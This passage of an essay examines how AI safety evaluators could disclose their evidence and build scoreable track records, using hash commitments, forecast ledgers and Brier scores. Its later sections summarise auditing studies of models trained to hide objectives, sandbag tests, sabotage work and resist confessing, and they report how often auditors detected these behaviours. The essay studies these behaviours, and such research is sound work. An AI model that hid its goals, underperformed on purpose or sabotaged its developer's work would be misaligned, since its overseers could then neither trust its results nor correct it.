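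The 2008 polling committee eventually obtained at least the minimum from 18 of 21 firms, a much higher rate than the scientists achieved. The two rates aren't really comparable, because the committee asked for basic facts rather than whole datasets. It also had a professional body behind it and spent more than a year on the work, while the scientists were relying on a promise from authors that nobody enforced. An ordinary reader who emails an AI evaluator is probably closer to the scientists' position.

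A firm that doesn't answer questions may lack staff rather than be acting in bad faith. In a passage quoted by CJR, the committee wrote that some firms said they supported disclosure but did little about it, while others had such thin margins that they had nobody to answer questions. Small evaluators will probably have the same problem, and they can reduce it by publishing anything they are asked for twice.

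A norm of publishing everything also fails if nobody enforces it. Reuel and colleagues found that public documentation for the median AI benchmark covered only 10.7% of the fields in their scheme. But anyone can see a gap in a public document, while only the sender knows that a request by email went unanswered.

It also matters whether people ask for the data or only for a description of the methods. Political scientists discredited Michael LaCour's study of attitudes to gay marriage in 2015, after they failed to replicate it and then found pervasive irregularities in the original responses. HuffPost (2015) quoted a *New York Times* article pointing out that no polling firm released such respondent-level data promptly. A description of methods would not have been enough, because a person who invents data can describe an excellent method. For AI evaluations, the nearest equivalent to respondent-level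 data is the transcripts of what the model did. Where the evaluator can't publish these, they may be the material most worth supplying on request.

### Whether open pollsters are more accurate

If open pollsters are also more accurate, a reader can learn something from an evaluator's openness without reading its methods. *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024), by the pollster-rating site 538, provides the best-known evidence. It compared firms that belonged to AAPOR's Transparency Initiative or shared data with the Roper Center, an archive at Cornell University, with firms that did neither. The open firms were over 3.5 points more accurate in the 2000 elections. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to about 1.8 points but was still statistically significant.

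However, 538 sorted the firms by their status in December 2023. The initiative formally opened in October 2014 (Johnson, *AAPOR's Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches*), so joining it cannot have made anyone more accurate in 2000. Sharing data with Roper might have helped, but it seems more likely that careful firms chose to join later. The open group also consists of firms still operating in 2023, while the comparison group may include some that did poor work and closed. Both effects would widen the gap in the early years even if openness did not improve accuracy.

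An earlier dispute concerned another confounder, the number of polls each firm had published. In 2010 Silver gave firms a bonus if they belonged to a polling council or had pledged support for AAPOR's initiative by 1 June. The Monmouth University Polling Institute, one of the pollsters he rated, pointed out that the general invitation to join went out only on 7 June. The early supporters had helped plan the initiative or happened to attend the conference where AAPOR presented it.

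On Silver's error score, where lower is better, the open firms averaged −0.63 and the others +0.68. But 70% of the open firms had published ten or more polls, compared with 19% of the others, and firms with few polls tend to have larger errors. Among firms with ten or more polls, the averages were −0.32 and +0.03, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap among firms with fewer polls was much larger, but only eight of those firms counted as open. Silver's statistical model, which included openness along with whether a firm was partisan or polled online, explained about 3% of the variation in the scores.

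538's newer ratings measure openness more directly, giving each poll since 2016 up to ten points for what the pollster disclosed, such as question wording and the size of key subgroups. 538 says that pollsters who hide such information tend to be less accurate in later elections, even when their earlier record is good. This is better evidence because the openness comes before the accuracy. Mark Blumenthal, a pollster who helped design the measure, found a similar pattern in 2022. 538 first reported that he had found it "in the long run", then corrected this to a single election cycle.

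So openness is probably a sign of a good pollster, but there is much less reason to think that it improves a pollster's work. HuffPost similarly treats Silver's membership criteria as a proxy for a firm's standards rather than a measure of them. AAPOR's guidance on 2024 election polls is similarly careful, calling transparency the best single indicator of an organisation that is "trying to do high-quality research". If the same holds for AI evaluators, voluntary openness is some evidence that an evaluator is confident in its work. A law requiring all evaluators to be open would remove that signal, because careless ones would comply too, but it would still let outsiders find mistakes.

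### Different details for different readers

Tiered disclosure gives each audience its own level of detail, so some information is available without a request. ISED describes three audiences, and Kalkar and colleagues have a more elaborate scheme for verification organisations.

| Reader | ISED | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, with nothing that would help misuse | A structured statement of what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limits |
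| Government and oversight bodies | More sensitive details, under controls | The full report and record for the oversight body, and for a regulator or court if the company must fix something |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | The full report and record |
| A business that uses the model | No separate level | Findings about its own system, without the developer's secrets |
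| People resolving a dispute | No separate level | The parts relevant to the dispute |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | No separate level | Anonymous patterns across many evaluations |

The schemes differ most in who decides what each audience sees. ISED leaves this to the evaluator, who considers what each audience could do with the information. Kalkar and colleagues would fix the levels in advance, have an oversight body check whether the evaluator's demands for information are proportionate, and send disputes over access to an arbitration authority whose decisions bind both sides. ISED's approach can be used now, but it lets evaluators decide whether to disclose their own embarrassing mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues' approach deals with that problem but needs institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

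Both leave out independent researchers who want to check the work but belong to no official body. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, they get the public statement, which doesn't have to contain the test materials or raw results. ISED might admit some researchers as "trusted actors", but its examples are governments, designated networks and oversight bodies. Yet outside researchers exposed the faulty answer keys in τ-bench.

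A right to request the withheld material would fill this gap. One possible model is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Kalkar and colleagues mention in another context. Under that law, researchers who want data from a platform must show that access is necessary and proportionate to their research, and the company may propose alternative data. An evaluator could accept requests on the same terms, so long as a third party settles disagreements.

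Both schemes also place the developer near the top, which is awkward. Hiding test questions from the public to keep them out of training data makes little sense if the evaluator then gives them to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations need to protect the evaluator's private information as well as the developer's, and that current methods do this badly. For example, when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to read every question. An evaluator that says it is protecting its test from contamination should therefore explain what stops the developer from keeping a copy.

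### The case for requests and the case for open evidence

Spoiled tests make the best argument for requests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a simple model of how a test question loses its value. A question's power to separate strong models from weaker ones is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models can anticipate the question. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, separates nobody. If publication raises z from 0.1 to 0.6, the question loses more than half its power. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing harder questions climbs ever more steeply, so each spoiled question becomes more expensive to replace as models improve.

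They conclude that publishing questions reduces a test's validity while publishing procedures increases it, and they recommend keeping questions secret and procedures open. This is plausible, but publishing some procedures may also reduce validity. Their definition of z includes developers who optimise for a test's format or scoring rule, which are procedures. An evaluator that explains exactly how its automated judge recognises a refusal may teach developers to satisfy the judge. The better conclusion is that most procedures are safe to publish and that an evaluator should have a specific reason for each one it withholds.

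Evaluators also have reason to answer selected people privately when material is dangerous or contains developers' trade secrets. Cost is a less convincing reason, because an evaluator that publishes its files has to clean and explain them only once, rather than for every new reader. Answering requests saves money mainly on bulky material that few people want, such as thousands of transcripts that someone must first check for secrets.

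In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their verdicts. Her subject is the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests. Any verdict therefore depends on difficult judgment calls by the evaluator. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think they should have to trust those judgment calls. With the evidence published, scientists can make up their own minds.

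Her premise has support from outside her employer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation.

Cotra expects several benefits. Competing developers would learn from each other's safety work, which they mostly do through public documents because private sharing is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Evaluators would also have to prove themselves, so it would be harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

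Supplying methods on request only partly serves the last of these purposes. A scientist who reads the evidence under a confidentiality agreement may find a serious error and be unable to tell others about it. If ten scientists do so separately, none of them knows what the others found. Supplying methods on request hardly serves the first purpose, because a developer is unlikely to approve a competitor's request. Cotra sees a benefit in competitors learning from these methods, while developers fear it, and which of them is right depends on the detail. A description of how a company monitors its agents could make every company safer, whereas a description of how it trains them might mostly make competitors faster.

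Her argument is weaker for reusable tests in biology or hacking. Methods are unsettled there too, so readers have just as much reason to distrust the evaluator's judgment, but publishing the evidence could spoil the test or help an attacker. Her argument applies much better to investigations of past incidents. For example, METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face described a single event, with no test to protect for later use. Even so, Cotra says METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and she expects limited staff time and redactions to prevent evaluators from being fully open.

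The argument also depends on methods staying unsettled. Once scientists agree on how to run a test, a reader mostly needs to know that a competent person followed the agreed steps, and the raw evidence matters less. Some parts of evaluation are already close to that agreement. For example, nobody needs the raw files to calculate the margin of error on a simple test score. Scientists are far from agreeing on how to judge whether a model is secretly working against its developer. On that question, evaluators should publish the most evidence, and a verdict whose evidence is available only on request deserves the least trust.

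### Proving that a secret plan existed

Preregistering a test plan reassures readers less when the plan is secret, because they can't see whether the evaluator changed it after the results came in. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to document and justify any changes and to separate planned tests from later exploration in the report. A cryptographic hash lets an evaluator prove later what the original plan was without publishing the plan now.

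A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct two files with the same string.

The evaluator writes its plan in a file, including the questions, the scoring rule and the result that would count as dangerous. It adds a long random number to the file and publishes the file's hash before testing starts. After the results are out, it releases the file to the public or, if the contents are dangerous, gives it to a trusted reader. Whoever receives the file recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

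The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if outsiders know the evaluator's usual template and only the pass mark is secret, they could write out the plan with each whole-number pass mark from 0 to 100, hash all 101 versions and see which one matches. With a long random number in the file, they would have to guess that too.

A match proves that the evaluator had this exact text when it published the hash. If the pass mark was 20%, the evaluator cannot have raised it to 30% after the model scored 25%. An evaluator could backdate a post on its own website, though, so it should send the hash to a government institute or a public timestamping service instead.

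The hash doesn't show whether the plan was good, whether the evaluator followed it, whether they reported every result, or whether they had run the test privately before writing the plan. Until somebody sees the file, readers know only that some file exists.

An evaluator could also cheat with hashes by publishing 101 of them, one for each possible pass mark, and later revealing only the plan that suits the result. To prevent this, evaluators could register one numbered hash for each assessment and promise to reveal the plan behind every hash by a set date, at least to a trusted reader. Readers could also use the register to check for missing reports. If an evaluator has registered ten plans and published seven reports, they can ask about the other three.

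Hashing the questions individually lets outsiders check part of a secret test without seeing all of it. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions and publishes a separate hash of each question and its answer, with a different random number included in each hash. A checker then picks 50 questions at random, and the evaluator reveals only those. The evaluator can't swap in better questions after the checker picks, because they wouldn't match the published hashes. If 5% of all the answers are wrong, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The evaluator has to retire the 50 revealed questions afterwards but can keep using the other 950.

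## How a track record is built and scored

A hash can prove that an evaluator wrote a prediction down before the outcome, but the prediction can't be scored unless people can tell whether it came true. Most conclusions in evaluation reports can't be scored for this reason. Suppose a report concludes that "the model is unlikely to enable serious misuse", and next spring a gang uses the model to write half of a ransomware program. The evaluator can reply that the gang would have managed without it, or that "unlikely" never meant impossible.

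*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a blog post about predictions of advanced AI, gives the example of a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, declines to say when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. By the post's standard, forecasts count as a track record only if the forecaster registered them in advance, gave probabilities, worded them so that people agree on whether the event happened, and made enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

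### Turning a verdict into a claim

To make the sentence about misuse scoreable, the evaluator has to decide what each word commits it to. "Unlikely" becomes a probability, say 5%. "Serious misuse" becomes a kind of event with a minimum size. "Enable" is harder, because nobody can rerun history without the model, so the evaluator settles for a public finding by someone who has seen the evidence. The result might be:

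> If the developer releases version 2.1 by 1 March 2027 with the safeguards listed in the assessment, and keeps them in place, there is a 5% chance that by 1 March 2028 a court, a government agency or the developer will publicly conclude that the model gave substantial help in a cyberattack that cost its victims at least $10 million. By 1 June 2028, three named people who work for neither company will decide the outcome by majority vote, using public documents.

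Everything before "there is a 5% chance" is the condition. If the developer cancels the release or removes the safeguards, the claim is void and gets no score. Without the condition, the evaluator would get credit for predicting that an unreleased model would do no harm.

The last sentence, the resolution rule, also has to cover awkward cases. The attackers may have used three different models, or estimates of the damage may range from $8 million to $12 million. People tend to skip this step because they imagine an event so dramatic that nobody could dispute it. The blog post finds the same overconfidence in predictions about artificial general intelligence. Even the best-known question about it on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had ambiguities that could have made it impossible to settle. One precaution is to invent a few borderline news stories and write down in advance how each would count.

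The precise claim is narrower than the original verdict because it leaves out biological weapons, fraud, and any attack that nobody traces to the model. An evaluator would need perhaps five or ten such claims to replace one vague verdict, and they still wouldn't cover everything the verdict seemed to cover. So the evaluator should keep the verdict in prose and attach the claims to it.

### The ledger

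The claims go into a ledger. These four entries are invented:

| No. | Registered | Claim (shortened) | Probability | Decision due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 Feb 2027 | Model A gives substantial help in a $10 million cyberattack | 5% | June 2028 | Open |
| 15 | 3 Feb 2027 | Outside testers publish a way past Model A's biology safeguards within 90 days | 40% | June 2027 | True |
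| 16 | 20 Mar 2027 | The same for Model B | 30% | July 2027 | Void (release cancelled) |
| 17 | 2 Apr 2027 | A second team gets Model C to complete a set hacking task | 10% | Sept 2027 | Withdrawn 1 June (scoring error) |

The evaluator records each claim before anyone knows the outcome, numbers the entries consecutively so that a gap would show, and never deletes an entry. A third party should hold a copy. If a claim is confidential, the evaluator can publish its hash and reveal the text later.

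Revised forecasts need a scoring rule, because a forecaster who can revise freely can be right about everything by the final day. Suppose an evaluator gives a claim a 5% probability for nine months, raises it to 60% for the last three, and the claim turns out to be true. If only the final figure counts, the evaluator looks fairly good. A fairer method weights each figure's score by the share of time it stood, so the misleadingly low 5% gets three-quarters of the weight. The ledger therefore has to keep the old figure, the new one, the date of the change and the reason for it.

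Withdrawing a claim is the easiest way to hide a mistake. The evaluator of Model C had a legitimate reason to withdraw its claim, but an evaluator could also withdraw one the day before evidence against it comes out, in effect deleting it from the record. The people who settle claims should therefore settle withdrawn ones too, on the original date, and the evaluator should report its results with and without them.

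Unresolved claims can also make a track record misleading. Suppose an evaluator has registered 40 claims that bad things would happen, and gave each a low probability. Twenty-four have resolved, three of them as true, and the other 16 are withdrawn, disputed or overdue. The evaluator could report that 3 in 24, or 12.5%, came true. But if none of the 16 unresolved claims were true, the figure would be 7.5%, and if all of them were, it would be 47.5%. Readers can work out this range only if the ledger includes the number of unresolved claims.

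### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each claim, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over all N claims:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Somebody who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

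Because the errors are squared, an evaluator can get its best expected score only by reporting the probability it really believes. Suppose it believes, correctly, that a claim has a 10% chance of coming true. Its expected score is 0.09 if it says 10%, and a worse 0.10 if it says 0% to sound reassuring or 20% to sound cautious.

Suppose an evaluator gives 20 claims a 10% probability each, and 5 come true. The 5 contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each and the other 15 contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each, for a total of 4.2 and an average of 0.21. On its own that number means little to most people. It becomes more useful when split into three parts:

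Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group together all the claims with the same stated probability.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of the group that came true. It measures calibration, and despite the name, a lower figure is better. Here it is (0.10 − 0.25)² = 0.0225.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share that came true in each group and the share that came true overall. A higher figure is better, because it means that the evaluator separated the riskier cases from the safer ones. With only one group there is nothing to separate, so it is 0.
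- Uncertainty is the overall share that came true, multiplied by the share that didn't. Here it is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. It depends on the outcomes alone, and the evaluator's probabilities don't affect it.

The evaluator's Brier score of 0.21 equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0225 − 0 + 0.1875. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) shows that reliability and resolution are differences between scores. Replacing each 10% forecast with the 25% that actually occurred improves the score from 0.21 to 0.1875, and this gain of 0.0225 is the reliability term. Forecasting the overall rate of 25% every time would also score 0.1875, so the recalibrated forecasts do no better and resolution is 0.

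Suppose a second evaluator assesses the same 20 claims. It gives 10 of them a 10% probability, of which 1 comes true, and the other 10 a 40% probability, of which 4 come true. It is perfectly calibrated, and its resolution is 0.0225 because both groups are 15 points from the overall rate. Its score is 0 − 0.0225 + 0.1875 = 0.165. This evaluator would be much more useful to a developer deciding where to add safeguards, because its forecasts show which claims are more likely to come true.

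An evaluator can also have good resolution while its probabilities are wrong. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of weather researchers, says that a forecast system has resolution if it can separate one type of outcome from another, even when its forecasts are wrong. If an evaluator's "10%" claims consistently come true 30% of the time, and its "40%" claims 70% of the time, readers who know this can adjust the figures and still use them. Poor resolution is worse because no adjustment can fix it.

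These parts are only estimates, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives formulas for how much they vary from one sample to another. With 20 claims at 10%, even a perfectly calibrated evaluator will have a reliability term of 0.0045 on average rather than 0, because the number that come true usually won't be exactly two. It would see 5 or more come true about 4% of the time. That makes 5 out of 20 suspicious but not conclusive, since a reader who checks 25 well-calibrated evaluators should expect one of them to look this bad by chance. The second evaluator's success could also be due to chance. If it had sorted the claims into two groups of ten at random, the low group would have contained at most one of the five that came true about 15% of the time.

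The 4% figure also holds only if the claims are independent. If one new jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) made all five claims true in the same week, the evaluator's error was closer to one mistake than five.

### Misses and false alarms

Many evaluators issue a pass or a fail without a probability. For these verdicts, the miss rate is the share of dangerous models that the evaluator passed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that it failed. Weather services use the same measures. The Japan Meteorological Agency, for example, defines the hit rate as the number of events it forecast correctly divided by the number that occurred, and the miss rate as one minus the hit rate.

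Suppose an evaluator examines 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It fails 8 of the dangerous ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but 9 of its 17 warnings, or 53%, were wrong. JMA distinguishes this last figure, the false-alarm *ratio*, from the false-alarm rate, and evaluators should too. In this example, a developer can correctly say that most of the evaluator's warnings are wrong, and the evaluator can correctly say that it clears 90% of sound models.

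None of this shows up in overall accuracy. The evaluator in the example judged 89 models correctly, but it would have judged 90 correctly by passing every model without testing any.

An evaluator can reduce either rate by becoming stricter or more lenient, so it should always report both. The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that deliberately over-predicting a rare event can be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. Suppose an unflagged danger does society twenty times as much harm as a needless delay does a developer. The evaluator should then recommend a delay whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above about 5%, and near that threshold about 19 of every 20 warnings will be false alarms. So that it doesn't have to exaggerate the danger to justify a warning,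 the evaluator can record "8% likely to be dangerous" and "delay the release" as separate entries. Readers can then score the forecast and debate the recommendation separately.

### When harms are rare

A record of 30 assessments with no known failures is too short to show that an evaluator rarely fails. An evaluator that wrongly cleared a dangerous model in 5% of assessments would have about a 21% chance of a clean run of 30. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9.5%, the rate at which a clean run of 30 would happen one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 assessments without a failure.

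The Brier score doesn't help much in judging forecasts of rare disasters. If the real chance of a disaster is 1%, an evaluator who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099. One who says 0.1%, understating the danger tenfold, can expect about 0.00998. The two scores differ by less than 1%, which is too little to detect in an evaluator's lifetime.

The best remedy is to register claims about more common events that must happen, or usually happen, before the harm can occur. A $10 million cyberattack is too rare to tell us much about an evaluator's accuracy, but outside testers get past safeguards often enough that an evaluator could be scored on such predictions several times a year. Entry 15 in the invented ledger is a claim of this kind. If an evaluator is badly calibrated on these common events, we have little reason to trust it on the rare ones. Good calibration on common events is weaker evidence,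 because an evaluator may predict jailbreaks well and still misjudge what criminals would do with them.

### When a warning works

A correct warning can look like a mistake if developers act on it. Suppose an evaluator fails ten models, six of them dangerous, and the developers repair all ten before release. No harm follows, so a record based only on outcomes shows ten false alarms instead of four. A correct pass can also look like a mistake, because a developer may respond to it by relaxing a safeguard, and any resulting harm then counts against a verdict that was right when the evaluator gave it.

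A condition such as "if the developer releases this version unchanged" prevents the false scoring, but it also voids a warning whenever the developer changes the model in response. An evaluator whose worst findings always lead to repairs will therefore never get a score for them. Medical researchers might randomise to solve a similar problem, but nobody should release a dangerous model to find out whether the evaluator was right.

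An evaluator's claim works better when it is about the tested version rather than the world after release. The developer keeps a frozen copy, and the evaluator predicts what a second team with the same access and four weeks would find in it. If the second team can get the unrepaired model to break into a practice network, the warning was right, whatever the developer did in the meantime. The second team may share the first one's blind spots, so this checks the verdict less thoroughly than real attackers would, but it can check warnings that no other method can.

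### Easy claims and other tricks

CAWCR gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of a high-quality forecast with little value. Similarly, an evaluator could predict that a small model for summarising emails won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon, and could easily add a dozen claims like it.

Padding of this sort greatly improves a score. If the evaluator who scored 0.21 on 20 claims adds 80 easy ones, gives each a 1% probability, and none comes true, the overall score improves to about 0.042. A common correction, the skill score, compares an evaluator with somebody who knew only the overall rate of true claims and stated it every time, but it doesn't remove the effect of padding. The evaluator did 12% worse than that person on the original 20 claims and does 11% better on all 100, because that person gives every claim the same probability, while the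 evaluator knew which ones were easy.

The best remedy is to let someone other than the evaluators choose the claims. A regulator, or a group of large buyers, could put the same ten claims to every evaluator for each major model and compare only those answers. Evaluators could still register other claims under a separate heading.

An evaluator can also inflate its record by splitting one safe prediction into ten and counting ten successes. Grouping related claims prevents this. Someone who owns 32 small firms could have each predict a different sequence of five coin tosses, then advertise the one that got all five right. A public register of each firm's owner would expose this. Evaluators are probably most tempted to judge their own claims generously, so they should name outsiders in advance to decide the outcomes.

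### Old records and new models

An evaluator that has assessed chatbots accurately for three years may not know how to assess a group of agents that work for days unsupervised. If it has since replaced its tests, part of its record reflects methods it no longer uses. Kalkar and colleagues make a related point about official approval, which they think should cover defined categories of work. Under their proposal, approval to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't extend to evaluating a company's hacking tools.

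The remedy is to label each entry with the kind of system, the type of risk and the method, and to show readers the part of the record that resembles the current case. That part may support a much weaker claim than the full record. If only 6 of the 30 clean assessments involved agents, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for agents is about 39% rather than 9.5%. When an evaluator changes its method, it can also run both the old and new versions on a few models. If the verdicts are similar, the older entries are still useful evidence.

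### Testing evaluators on planted flaws

An evaluator can get evidence much faster by examining models whose flaws somebody else already knows. Forensic laboratories routinely take proficiency tests, in which an outside provider sends them samples with known answers and scores their analysis. Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI evaluators, with an accredited provider that follows ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for organisations that run such tests. Where possible, they would mix the test cases into routine work, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests and can't make a special effort on them.

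Planted flaws solve several of the problems above. The provider can plant as many as it likes, a warning can't change the answer, and the evaluator doesn't choose the questions. An evaluator that missed 3 of 30 planted flaws would have a miss rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 27%. That range is still wide, but the evaluator could obtain it without waiting for a real-world failure.

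Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told VentureBeat that the company wanted to study hidden objectives in the laboratory before models had them "in a scary way in practice" (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*).

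The exercise doesn't show that evaluators with deep access will find hidden objectives in real models. The planted objective was to do whatever the automated graders used in training would score highly, and the researchers had instilled it partly by training the model on documents that described it. According to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a post by a member of Anthropic's alignment team, these documents more or less explained what was going on, and an auditor who found one immediately understood most of the picture. A real model with a bad objective probably wouldn't come with such documents. The exercise also couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in a sound model, because all four examined the same flawed one.

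Later exercises included sound models, and the results were very different. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team had to identify the underperformers. To win, the second team had to assign each underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming deliberately, assign each sound model at most 50%, and support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, having missed one underperformer and accused all three sound models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

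*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports Anthropic's successor to the 2025 exercise. The company trained three versions of Claude to sabotage its internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An auditor who does similar work before real releases had two hours to tell them apart, using about 2,100 transcripts that an automated agent had produced. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. For each saboteur, he added that he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

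Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. This may be the most practical finding of the exercise for anyone who relies on evaluators, because an evaluator short of time will be tempted to read only the summary.

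One team of experts got one model right in 160 hours, while one auditor got five right in two hours. The main difference was probably how much effort went into deceiving the investigators. At the Security Institute, the team that prepared the models was trying to defeat the investigators and had given even the sound models odd habits, such as double negatives, to attract suspicion. Anthropic's saboteurs did not conceal their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their audits would catch an overt saboteur. The samples are also very small. Somebody tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, and catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. Taylor and colleagues likewise say that their sample is too small to estimate error rates.

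Human exercises will probably always be small, because a person who has learned the answer can't repeat the test and building a good one is slow. A researcher who worked on the 2025 model estimated that it took 8 to 12 months of one person's time, though another of similar quality might take 1.5 to 3. AI agents can repeat a test many times because they can start each attempt afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent given the 2025 challenge found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to get stuck on an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents eased that problem and raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers had used the same challenge to develop them.

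Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four versions of the same model, 56 in all, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. These rates are generous because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which would be impractical when evaluating real models. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure false alarms.

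The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, which the averages don't show. When they trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. When they trained it on example conversations instead, the tool gave only modest gains, which largely disappeared once they also used the stronger method of training the model not to confess. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found something similar in models with planted race or gender biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the auditing agent found it, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect). The provider of a proficiency test can therefore make nearly any evaluator look good or bad. The provider should be independent of both the evaluator and the developer, and a published result should include an explanation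 of how the provider planted the flaws.

None of these exercises measured whether success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones, and it isn't clear which kind is harder to find. Planted flaws may be easier to find because the training that creates them leaves traces. But they may also be harder. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a truly deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which might give it away, whereas the institute trained underperformance directly into its models.

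For now, failure on planted flaws is more informative than success. If an evaluator can't find a saboteur that isn't trying to hide, we have little reason to trust it to find one that is. Success shows that the evaluator's staff are competent with their tools and that the tools can detect that sort of flaw under those conditions. Kalkar and colleagues warn against concluding more than this, because showing that somebody applies a method properly doesn't establish that the method supports the conclusion. The institute notes that the methods that showed promise in its exercise need deeper access than outside evaluators often get, so passing a proficiency test with full access to the weights doesn't show what an evaluator can do through an ordinary chat window.

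In its post, Anthropic's alignment team warns that if all the evidence comes from planted flaws, researchers may develop techniques that work only on planted flaws. The team suggests also testing auditors on released models in which users have since discovered natural faults, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people too much. An evaluator that finds the flattery without a hint has shown that it can detect a fault nobody planted. But these faults are now well known, and the team notes that auditing is usually trivial for someone who already knows roughly what to look for. The test would work best with recent faults that the developer has confirmed but not yet announced. Even then, it can only score evaluators on faults that someone has already found.

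## Past AI assessments compared with what happened later

No AI evaluator seems to publish a full record of its claims with probabilities, deadlines and outcomes. But some have published dated estimates, corrections and accounts of their own failures, which outsiders can compare with later evidence. Sometimes the comparison shows only that an evaluator measured something badly and then corrected it, which tells us little about how well it predicts. Quite often the later evidence doesn't show whether a claim was right, because the claim was too vague or people still dispute the outcome.

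### METR's corrected time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is a model's 50% time horizon. METR gives the model a set of mostly software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR keeps the current figures and a dated list of additions and corrections on a public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

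METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the results. But its software also penalised large values of β, so every curve came out slightly too flat, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% further out. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, for example, a curve with β = 1 puts its horizon at 4 hours, while one with β = 0.8 puts it at about 5.7.

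METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026 and explained it in a post later that month (METR, 2026). The fix cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The news site Aigazine reported that METR's original estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate was just under 12 hours.

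This was a corrected measurement, not a failed prediction, and the correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already stated. But METR's interval did not account for this kind of error. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. An error in the formula would affect every resample, so the interval would not reveal it.

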